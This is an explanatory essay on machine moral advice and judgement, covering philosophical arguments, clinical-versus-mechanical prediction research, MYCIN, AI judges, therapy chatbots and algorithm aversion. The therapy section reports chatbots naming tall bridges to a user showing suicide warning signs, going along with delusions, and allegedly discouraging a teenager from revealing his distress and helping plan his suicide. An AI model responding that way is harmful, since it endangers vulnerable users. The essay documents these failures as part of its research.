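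Sparrow takes his explanation from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who can't hand it over as they could hand a problem with an engine to anyone competent to solve it. In Sparrow's view, Adam remains responsible for the choice whoever advises him, and his character and history are part of what he has to think about. Sparrow also thinks moral questions have right and wrong answers, so Adam may not choose whatever he likes.

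This doesn't yet rule out a machine adviser, because it is just as true when the adviser is human. Sparrow accepts that seeking advice can be a sign of taking a decision seriously. His case against machines therefore depends on a further claim, about what gives moral advice its force. The most valuable advice, he says, comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma, and part of its weight comes from the life that person has led. A remark can be profound when a moral exemplar makes it and banal on a tea towel. Machines have no lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and no faces or voices in which we could see whether they are serious. They can't stand behind their words, so at most they can advise Adam as a book can. (A similar thought lay behind one reading of Weizenbaum's claim about unacceptable bases, on which a judge should be someone to whom prison means something.)

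Sparrow is right that we listen differently to someone who has sat beside a dying parent. Such a person may notice things that others would miss, and we have some evidence that they know what they are talking about. But once an adviser has stated a consideration, Adam can often assess it for himself. The fact that Zack kept renewing his organ donor card is relevant whether Adam learns it from a widow or an app. Sparrow accepts this for facts and for what he calls theoretical advice, but objects that such advice often fails to move people. That may be a reason for Adam to talk to the widow as well, but not to ignore the app.

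Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with a different version of the story. Adam now has an AI called Hal, which has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. He is desperate and time is running out. He considers flipping a coin, but that seems flippant, so he asks Hal, because nobody knows him better and nobody knew his father better than he did. Hal works out what Adam should do in light of his values and history and his father's values. Adam understands that there is no perfect answer and that he alone is responsible for the outcome. Gogoshin thinks this Adam deserves no criticism, and adds that someone might well read a message on the tea towel, think about it and decide to live by it.

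Gogoshin's version is more sympathetic, but it changes two things at once. Hal knows Adam, and Adam is also more thoughtful than he was in Sparrow's story. If we gave this more thoughtful Adam the original app, we might not criticise him much either, in which case Sparrow's story shows only that the original Adam was shallow.

Inferring what someone should choose from what they would choose is also risky. A program that had watched Ruth for years might correctly predict that she will take the £450 and feel bad about it. Gogoshin wants Hal's advice to reflect Adam's values and not just his habits, but Hal has to infer the values largely from the habits. Gogoshin also concedes that a good adviser should point out considerations someone has missed, which may require the adviser to hold different values.

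Gogoshin's remaining objections are about whether machines could *act* morally. People usually know what is right but fail to do it through selfishness or weakness of will, and a machine may follow its own advice more easily. Sparrow holds that being moral requires the capacity for remorse, but Gogoshin suggests that a machine might detect and respond to what matters morally without that capacity. Neither point helps Adam much, since he needs moral advice rather than a machine that can act morally.

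### Are there moral experts?

Sparrow denies that ethical expertise exists, and points out that people who teach ethics don't seem to behave any better than anyone else. But the philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes three kinds of moral expert: people who are unusually good at reaching true moral judgements, people who act unusually well, and people with unusual insight into the nature of morality. An ethics professor who cheats on his taxes isn't the second kind, but he may still be worth consulting for his judgement or insight. So poor conduct among ethicists doesn't refute the idea of a moral expert, and a machine could conceivably be good at judging or analysing moral questions without having a life of its own in which to act well.

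Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, answer the usual objections to moral expertise. One is that ethics has no objective truths to be expert about. They reply that even if it doesn't, we recognise experts in fields such as film criticism and economics, where judgements depend partly on values. Another objection is that moral philosophers disagree. They think people exaggerate this, because different theories often lead to the same conclusion, and where experts do disagree we can consult more than one, as we do with doctors. A third is that everybody is already a moral expert. They reply that we may all have to make moral judgements, but some of us are better at it.

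A harder problem is how to recognise an expert. If Ruth has to know the right answers to check an adviser's record, she hardly needs the adviser. Howell replies that she could check the record on questions she is sure about and then rely on the adviser for others. This assumes that an adviser who is good at easy questions is also good at hard ones, which is doubtful for people and perhaps more so for machines. Rodríguez-López and Rueda mention a better test. A man who reacts badly on the spur of the moment, and regrets it once he has cooled down, might notice that a friend's immediate reactions are regularly the ones he comes to endorse a couple of days later. He then has good evidence, without needing a theory of ethics, that the friend judges better than he does in the heat of the moment. One could test a chatbot in the same way, although this would only show that it agrees with the man's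 calmer self, which may also be wrong.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda conclude that a particular kind of AI system could qualify as a moral expert, because one definition they accept includes anyone who can help people see more clearly what they have good moral reasons to do, perhaps by asking questions. They leave open whether such a system would understand anything, since what matters to them is whether it helps the user understand. This definition is so broad that a machine could meet it fairly easily. But it doesn't require an expert to be right about what people should do, as Enoch's argument does.

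### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

Designers of an artificial moral advisor, an AI system that recommends what is morally right in a particular case, have to decide whose values it should apply. An advisor that simply announced the right answer would need an ethical theory, and people disagree about which theory is correct. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed to avoid this problem by having the system apply the user's own values, more impartially and with more information than the user could manage. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) lists ways such a system could learn those values. The user might fill in surveys or judge imaginary cases, and the system might ask questions to fill gaps or infer values from what the user does.

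Ruth might tell such an advisor that she ranks keeping her word above small financial gains, and that £150 counts as small unless she is behind with the rent. The advisor checks her bank balance, finds that she isn't, and recommends selling to her uncle. This seems useful for someone who has settled values but tends to forget them when offered £450. Since the values are hers, her deference is what Howell calls derivative, not the more troubling foundational kind.

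The obvious weakness is that Ruth's values may be bad. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, warn that the advisor could become an echo chamber for its user's moral views. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the advisor would have to reject some principles, such as one that told people to cause as much suffering as possible. But Galatolo and colleagues point out that deciding which principles to reject means taking a position on what is right, which the design was supposed to avoid.

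Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that supplies facts, asks users what they mean by their terms, points out faults in their logic and tests whether their judgements are ethically plausible, but doesn't recommend an action. If Ruth types that her uncle won't mind, the assistant asks how she knows, and whether she would mind if he did the same to her. She then makes her own decision, with better reasons than she started with or at least a clearer view of how weak her reasons are. Rodríguez-López and Rueda prefer this design to Giubilini and Savulescu's, which they think leaves the user too passive. They also say it removes the problem of deference, because the assistant gives users no verdict to defer to.

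That is mostly right, though an assistant can steer people by choosing which questions to ask, just as a chatbot can by choosing which consequences to mention. Lara and Deckers want their assistant to be neutral between ethical positions, but it still has to choose which question to ask first. O'Neill and colleagues list inescapable outside influences as one of the under-appreciated problems with all such assistants.

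A common objection to all these designs is that people who rely on them will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Rodríguez-López and Rueda dismissed this as an empirical claim without supporting data, and added that people might learn something from following an expert's advice. They were right about the data, but the benefits they expected also lacked supporting data, since the Socratic assistant was only a proposal. Without data, we can still ask which skills people would still practise with each design.

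An advisor that simply gave verdicts would leave Ruth little to practise. She would have to notice that there was a moral question, but after that she would only have to obey. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would also require her to state her values, which is useful practice, and they suggested that it could help her develop a habit of reflection. But the advisor would apply those values to the case for her. If Sliwa is right that recognising unfairness is like reading X-rays, applying her values is the skill Ruth most needs to practise, because a trainee radiologist doesn't learn to read X-rays by leaving them to her supervisor.

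The Socratic assistant does best by this test, because Ruth has to produce the arguments herself. But if it always supplies the questions, it might still weaken her ability to think of the right ones. Using it also takes effort. Someone who wants to avoid thinking about a promise can presumably find a chatbot that will just answer, so the people whose judgement most needs exercise may be the least likely to choose a Socratic assistant.

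Galatolo and colleagues favour something in between. Their assistant starts with abstract values, such as loyalty and fairness, works out what each requires in the situation, and then tests the likely consequences of each action against those requirements. It shows its reasoning throughout. For Ruth, loyalty might become "don't let your uncle find out from somebody else". She could disagree with that step and accept the rest. How much she would learn depends on whether she reads the steps and whether she tries to answer the question first. Likewise, in the X-ray comparison, a trainee who commits to a diagnosis before hearing the supervisor's finds out what she missed.

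### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Suppose Ruth has thought about the laptop and decided that selling it to her colleague is fine, and the chatbot then disagrees. What should she do with her own reasons? Lange (2025) compares two answers in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He writes about expert fields such as medicine and finance, but the distinction also applies to moral advice.

On the replacement view, which philosophers call preemptionism, Ruth should set her own reasons aside and believe whatever the more reliable adviser says. The argument for this is that if the adviser is right more often than she is, she is more likely to be wrong than right each time she overrules it, so mixing in her own opinion can only make her less accurate. On the evidence view, the adviser's verdict is one reason, perhaps a very strong one, that Ruth should weigh together with her own.

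Suppose again that Ruth is right about 70 per cent of such questions and the adviser about 90 per cent. The question has two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, either the adviser is right and Ruth is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or Ruth is right and the adviser is wrong, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. So the adviser is right in

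0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79 per cent

of their disagreements. On both views Ruth should conclude that she ought to sell to her uncle. The difference is that the replacement view has her 90 per cent confident and the evidence view only 79 per cent. When she and the adviser agree, the evidence view makes her *more* confident than the adviser's record alone would, at about 95 per cent.

The two views lead to different choices when Ruth knows something that the adviser doesn't. Suppose she remembers, but hasn't told the chatbot, that her uncle already owns a better laptop and offered to buy hers only because she was short of money. If people with this sort of inside knowledge are right 95 per cent of the time, the adviser is right in only about a third of its disagreements with them, so on the evidence view Ruth should keep her own opinion. If she followed the replacement view strictly, she would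 ignore what she had remembered and sell the laptop to a man who doesn't want it. Defenders of the replacement view could answer that she should tell the chatbot about the favour and accept the new verdict. That is sensible, but she first has to see that the favour matters, which takes some of the judgement she was supposed to set aside.

Lange defends a form of the evidence view in which people should defer to a proven AI system unless one of four conditions holds: the question falls outside the field the system was tested in, the system shows signs of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. This is closer to replacement with exceptions than to real weighing, since anyone who finds no exception simply defers. It also gives Ruth a reason not to defer even before she remembers anything about the favour.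 As far as she knows, nobody has tested the chatbot on promises between relatives, and its 90 per cent would be hard to establish because the standards here are what Moor called fuzzy. Lange himself thinks that few current AI systems would qualify for this deference. Ruth can still read the chatbot's reasons and consider them, as she would a stranger's.

Lange also argues that his view protects human skills, because people must stay competent enough to notice when an exception applies. But people don't stay competent just because a theory requires it. A doctor who finds no exception in 500 scans may well stop looking, and whether people actually defer in moral cases is a question for experiments. The evidence view also leaves Hills's objection unresolved, because Ruth can give the verdict the weight it deserves, arrive at 79 per cent, and still not know why she should keep her promise.

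In this case she could also ring her uncle. He can release her from the promise, which no adviser, however reliable, can do for him.

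## How well do machines judge compared with human experts?

The 90 per cent accuracy of Ruth's adviser was an assumption of the example, but psychologists have compared the accuracy of real experts and real formulas since the 1950s. Their results are the basis of the main argument against the restriction thesis. Human experts are inconsistent and often biased. If a machine judges better than they do, keeping it out harms the people whom the experts misjudge and the machine would have judged correctly.

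### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with a book in 1954. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the two methods this research compares. In the clinical method, a person thinks over the facts of a case informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. Both methods start from the same facts, so the comparison measures only how well each one combines them.

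Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives an example from his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. Professors there rated 111 graduate students a few years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equation using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Putting the three numbers on a common scale and simply adding them reached 0.48. (Dawes could use only 23 of the students for the committee's figure, so 0.19 is a rough estimate.)

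The same thing happened in other studies. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes for the experts or students who made the judgements and for three kinds of formula.

| What they predicted | People | Formula copying each person | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
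| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The formula in the third column knows nothing about the outcomes. A researcher records someone's judgements of many cases, finds the weights that best reproduce them, and then uses those weights in the person's place. It seems odd that a copy should beat the original, but there is a simple reason. Suppose a professor's rating of an applicant is

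J = M + e

where M is the weighted sum that best matches the professor's ratings and e is everything else that affected the rating, such as tiredness or a brilliant applicant just before. If e has nothing to do with how applicants turn out, then

correlation of J with outcome = correlation of M with outcome × (standard deviation of M / standard deviation of J)

If M and e vary equally, the last factor is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A policy that correlates 0.50 with later success then produces ratings that correlate only 0.35 with it. The copy does better because it applies the professor's policy the same way every time.

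This assumes that e is only noise. Meehl described a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears about the leg should ignore a formula based on his habits. Experts who overrule formulas usually believe they have found such an exception, but judging by the figures in the table, they are usually mistaken.

Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only whether each factor should count for or against. On average these did about as well as the copies, so the experts' views on how much each factor matters added almost nothing. Weights matter less than one would expect because different weighted sums of the same factors tend to be closely correlated. For example, if X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8.

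Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right for 74 per cent of them, while formulas that copied their judgements were right for 72 per cent. When a reanalysis rescaled the financial ratios, the formulas did better than the officers. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

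Dawes still saw a use for experts, because they know what to look for even though they are bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using their codes did. This is awkward for the restriction thesis, which typically has the computer supply the facts and a person make the final judgement, because on Dawes's evidence that is the step people do worst.

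Later evidence supports him, though less strongly. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the rest the two methods were about equally accurate, which is still a reason to use a formula where it costs less. In a few, the experts were more accurate.

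### The people a ban would harm

Dawes argued that if adding up a few numbers is the most accurate way to select or diagnose people, doing anything else is "cheating the people we serve". At a fair in Los Angeles, he overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on the basis of "mere numbers", without an interview, and ask how they could tell what she was like. Dawes thought that they couldn't, but that an interview wouldn't have helped. Her grades recorded three and a half years of work, and he considered it unethical conceit to believe that half an hour's conversation would reveal more.

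Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, and its staff get 30 per cent of them wrong, while a formula would get 27 per cent wrong. Refusing to use the formula then causes 300 extra mistakes a year. None of the 300 people affected can complain, because nobody knows who they are, whereas someone wronged by the formula can point to it. Weizenbaum would have accepted the extra mistakes, since he thought correct verdicts did not justify machine judges. But he should have had to explain why those 300 people ought to suffer them.

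A formula's consistency also has a disadvantage. A late developer turned down by one admissions committee may be accepted by another, but if every university uses the same formula, she will get the same answer everywhere. The outcome in the Oregon study was also a human judgement, so if the professors favoured a certain type of student, the formula that predicted their judgements best would favour that type too.

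### The MYCIN trials

Researchers can at least look up the outcomes of admissions and bankruptcies, whereas the builders of MYCIN, the program that advised on infections, wanted to test it on decisions that experts dispute. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in their account of the project, reports that the specialists knew they were assessing a computer and seemed to judge it more strictly for that reason, which is another reason to be wary of the approval rating that Moor cited.

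Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with human prescribers in a blind test. A physician who didn't know how the program worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed drugs for all ten from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put the prescriptions in a standard format and random order, and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere, who didn't know that one prescriber was a program. Each specialist rated every prescription, so each prescriber received 80 ratings.

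The evaluators found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists, 45 per cent for the junior doctor and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every infection that turned out to be treatable, while the student's did not in three cases.

The best Stanford specialist scored 62.5 per cent, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. The study therefore shows that the program was about as good as the best doctors on ten cases, not that it was better. The low scores all round may be the more useful finding. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as had four of the eight evaluators, so even a human specialist could hardly have satisfied all eight.

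MYCIN never entered routine use. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter by its builders, the main reasons were mundane. Most doctors were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. On a busy day this could take half an hour to an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving, and funding was hard to find. By late 1978 the program was only a demonstration, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge obsolete.

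Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using the same group's next program, ONCOCIN, in May 1981, without anyone having to decide whether a machine ought to advise doctors. The program recommended chemotherapy. It took only five to seven minutes of a doctor's time and replaced a form that the doctor would have filled in by hand.

### Expertise without rules

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer who studied decision making, argued that programs like MYCIN could become competent but never expert. They described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor tells him to, but an experienced driver does it without thinking, and may drive worse if she has to think about it. When a programmer asks for her rules, she can only remember the ones she was taught as a beginner, so a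 program built from them will drive like a careful beginner.

To test whether experts are really following rules very fast, the brothers asked a chess master, Julio Kaplan, to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players recognise good moves without calculating much, although the test involved only one player.

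Dawes's experts also had intuition, but simply adding up the relevant factors predicted outcomes better than they did. Intuition can still work well in driving and chess, because a driver or chess player learns within seconds or hours whether a decision was good. An admissions officer waits years to find out, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. In this respect, judges who pass sentence are more like admissions officers than chess players.

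The Dreyfus brothers were right that expertise goes beyond the rules experts can state, and this helps to explain why systems that learn from data overtook hand-written ones. But learning systems have also shown that computers can acquire such expertise. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat one of the strongest conventional chess programs after learning by playing against itself. It began with only the rules, and nobody had told it what a good position looks like. Hubert Dreyfus also thought that human understanding depends on having a body and caring what happens. Like Weizenbaum's similar claim, this may be true of understanding without predicting which tasks a machine will do badly.

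### Machines as judges

Weizenbaum's own examples were a judge and a therapist. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested a language model as a judge by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The case closely followed a real one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he could be guilty of aiding the crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

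The earlier researchers had varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or an unrepentant Serb who mocked the tribunal. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic man and gave the precedent little weight, although the defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question. GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent and gave the defendant's character little weight, as law students had done in another run of the experiment. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like a federal judge.

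Posner and Saran, quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), suggest that judges are right to depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes, and that a model that decides like a student is probably a worse judge than a professional. The second point is weak because students could be worse judges overall and still handle this question correctly.

The first is hard to apply to this case. Mercy towards a repentant man is a good reason for a shorter sentence, but the judges were deciding what the law of aiding and abetting covers. His later remorse does not change what he did during the war. The experiment changed the defendant's nationality along with his character, so some of what looks like compassion could be a preference for Croats over Serbs.

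Cynthia Norton, chief judge of a bankruptcy court in Missouri, describes another way to deal with a bad rule. If the law compels a bad result, she says she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote that urges the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers that they might regret asking for a ruling, and suggests that they settle. A test that records only the verdict leaves out these footnotes and warnings.

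A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a much more ordinary dispute. A woman is badly hurt in a car driven by her friend, and the court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Her damages for pain and suffering are $750,000, but Kansas limits such damages to $250,000. A Wyoming court would follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court would use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the one where both friends live.

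GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. Sixty-one federal judges, who had 50 minutes each, did so 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. Only some older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges. Sympathy had no effect on the judges either, so it can't explain their answers this time.

Posner and Saran point out that a South Dakota judge who chose the other state may have been using the discretion that the standard allows. That fairly defends some of the departures, but not those in Wyoming, where the rule leaves almost no discretion. The parties had a great deal at stake, and it is hard to see the value of a judge who decides such a case more or less at random. The argument about victims seems strong for disputes of this sort.

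Machine judgement is weaker where the law doesn't settle the answer. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) reject proposals to ask chatbots what a disputed contract or statute means, and conclude that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. Language models also don't automatically have the consistency that was the great advantage of Dawes's formulas. Posner and Saran cite a test in which researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win hypothetical disputes. When the researchers repeated exactly the same question, some of the models changed their answers on up to half of the disputes.

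Posner himself doesn't want the machine to decide close cases. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

### Machines as therapists

McCarthy had wanted to test therapy programs for efficacy and side effects, as drugs are tested. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College report such a test of Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model that they had trained on conversations written to reflect good therapy. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half of them Therabot for four weeks, and put the others on a waiting list.

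Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by about 6 points for those who used the chatbot Therabot and by less than 3 for those on the waiting list. Anxiety and worries about eating also eased more among Therabot users. They rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because no therapist took part. It compared Therabot with a waiting list, where people know they are getting nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from having any sympathetic program to use. But the trial does support Colby's argument that a program is better than nobody, since a waiting list is the right comparison for that claim. The trial also had a safeguard that ordinary chatbots lack. Staff read the messages and contacted participants 15 times over safety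 concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written.

Chatbots without such supervision can respond dangerously. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore and colleagues gave language models and commercial therapy bots messages that a therapist would recognise as warning signs. In one message, a user who had just lost his job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some of the bots named bridges. They also tended to go along with delusions that a therapist would gently question.

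That experiment shows that the replies were bad, but not that they injured any patients. The most serious evidence of injury comes from individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become their son's confidant over several months, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and helped him to plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Chat logs can show what the program wrote to him, but a single case can't show what he would have done without it, or how many people in the same state a chatbot has persuaded to ring a helpline.

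The best evidence of benefit comes from a supervised program designed for therapy, while the worst reports of harm come from a general chatbot that people used as a therapist on their own initiative. We can't infer much about one from the other. A ban on machine therapists would be easiest to enforce against programs like Therabot, and would do little to stop teenagers from talking to a homework assistant about their problems.

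### Machines in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder, in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), compared language models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of Americans given the same dilemmas. When asked whether to break a moral rule for the sake of a better result, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than the people did. They were also more altruistic in problems about cooperation, where somebody could make a sacrifice to benefit a group.

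The researchers then reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" changed places while the available actions stayed the same. This barely changed people's choices, but all the models except GPT-4o leaned towards "no", whichever action that meant. If the woman in the earlier example asks such a model whether she should give up her job to look after her father, it may answer "no", and it may also answer "no" if she asks whether she should keep her job and leave his care to others. She will probably ask only once, so she won't know that the answer depended on her wording.

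Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on an internet forum. They were largely absent from models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, so that training is the likely source. Perhaps developers, or the people who rate answers for them, reward caution, and the model learns that "no" is usually the cautious reply.

The chatbots in the study date from 2024, and companies repeat this stage of training for every new model, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The method is still useful, because anyone can ask a new model the same question in both wordings and see whether the advice changes.

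### Scoring answers without an answer key

Only one of the two biases is certainly a mistake. Advising the woman both to keep her job and to give it up is wrong whatever the right answer is, because the advice contradicts itself. Testers can find such contradictions without knowing any ethics. A strong preference for doing nothing may not be a mistake. Many philosophers think that killing one person is worse than letting two die, and by their standards a model that prefers inaction more often than most people do could be the wiser judge.

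More data would not resolve this, because someone would still have to decide whose opinions count as the right answers, as with Delphi. MYCIN's evaluators faced a milder version of the problem. They disagreed about which drugs to give, but they all wanted the patient to live, and a laboratory eventually identified the organism. People who disagree about a daughter's duties may have no shared goal and no comparable test.

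Dawes's favourite example of a formula in public life comes from Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet in 1974 and civil liberties groups objected. Two psychologists asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They named three aims: stopping a person from shooting back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim mattered, so the psychologists weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way satisfied everyone. It stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them.

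Dawes took this as another success for equal weights, and it did end the quarrel. But equal weights were a moral choice that nobody had defended, and the result was easy to accept mainly because the new bullet beat the old one on every count. Only eight of the bullets were worth considering, since each of the others was less effective and more harmful than some other bullet. Choosing among the eight meant deciding how much risk to a bystander is acceptable for the sake of a police officer's safety, which ballistics tests could not settle.

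## Do people trust a computer's advice more than a person's?

In experiments on questions of fact, prediction and practical choice, people tend to follow a computer's advice more readily than another ordinary person's. But they often prefer a human expert to the computer, and many abandon the computer after seeing it make mistakes. These results do not support a general distrust of machines, though moral advice needs experiments of its own. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) recounts that researchers took such distrust for granted for decades before anyone tested it, and repeated stories like the one about Paul Meehl. When Meehl reported in the 1950s that formulas predicted better than clinical psychologists, the psychologists reacted with what Daniel Kahneman later called "hostility and disbelief".

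### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists usually study reliance with a judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, estimates something, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers use these to calculate the weight of advice, the ratio used earlier for the caseworkers Ana and Ben. If you guess that a photograph shows 100 people, an adviser says 140 and you change your answer to 120, the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if you ignored the advice and 1 if you adopted it completely. To compare advisers, a researcher can give everybody the same number and change only the label. If people move further towards advice labelled "algorithm", the quality of the advice can't be the reason.

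The ratio can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1 when the first guess is close to the advice. For example, someone who guesses 139, is advised 140 and gives a final answer of 135 gives the advice a weight of −4. Logg and colleagues therefore count weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1.

How much weight *should* advice get? Suppose you and one adviser are equally accurate and your errors are unrelated. If you give the advice a weight of w, your expected squared error, as a share of what it was before, is

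(1 − w)² + w²

The squared error is smallest when w, the weight given to the advice, is 0.5, which halves it. People typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards the advice, so they miss some of this improvement, but a weight of 0.3 still removes 42 per cent of the squared error.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. So people discount nearly all advice, and someone who ignores most of a computer's advice may ignore just as much of a person's. An experiment can only reveal distrust of computers if it also tests advice from a person.

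### Expert systems in the 1990s

*Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) compared how 84 people judged advice from an expert system and from a human adviser. Given the same arguments, the participants thought the expert system more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. According to Logg and colleagues, the participants were working on logic problems and agreed more with an argument when they believed it came from the expert system.

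Trusting a program is harmless if its advice is right. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) studied people whose expert system gave wrong advice. Thirty-six of them accepted the advice every time, and they reported less mental effort than the others. Perhaps they didn't check the advice because they trusted the program, but people who dislike effort might have agreed just as readily with a confident human.

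### After the computer makes a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people distrust a computer's advice. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They used eight pieces of information about each real former student to predict how well that student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. All but the last group learned the right answer after each prediction.

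The participants then had to bet on either themselves or the model for the next ten students, earning a dollar for each forecast that came close enough. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't.

This happened again when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet people who saw this were still among the least likely to choose it.

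Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and explained it by a difference in how people react to human and algorithmic errors. If you leave your usual route to avoid traffic and arrive late, you will probably shrug it off, but you may stop trusting your satnav if it makes the same mistake. Confidence ratings support their explanation. People became less confident in the model after seeing its mistakes, but usually didn't become less confident in a human after seeing the human's larger mistakes.

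Answers to another question in the larger airline study complicate this. People with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. (The true figures were 6 and 2.) Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected about 16 and 9. Both figures were roughly half as high, so these people had learned from human mistakes too. They still thought the model would be right nearly twice as often as they would, yet they were less willing to bet on it.

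People had good reason to lower their opinion of the model, since their initial opinion was far too high, but not to choose the worse forecaster. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human, as if the model had to be clearly better before they would bet on it.

But "aversion" is a strong word for some of these results. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Of these, most bet on the model even if they had seen its errors (55 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not seen its forecasts).

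### The same number under two labels

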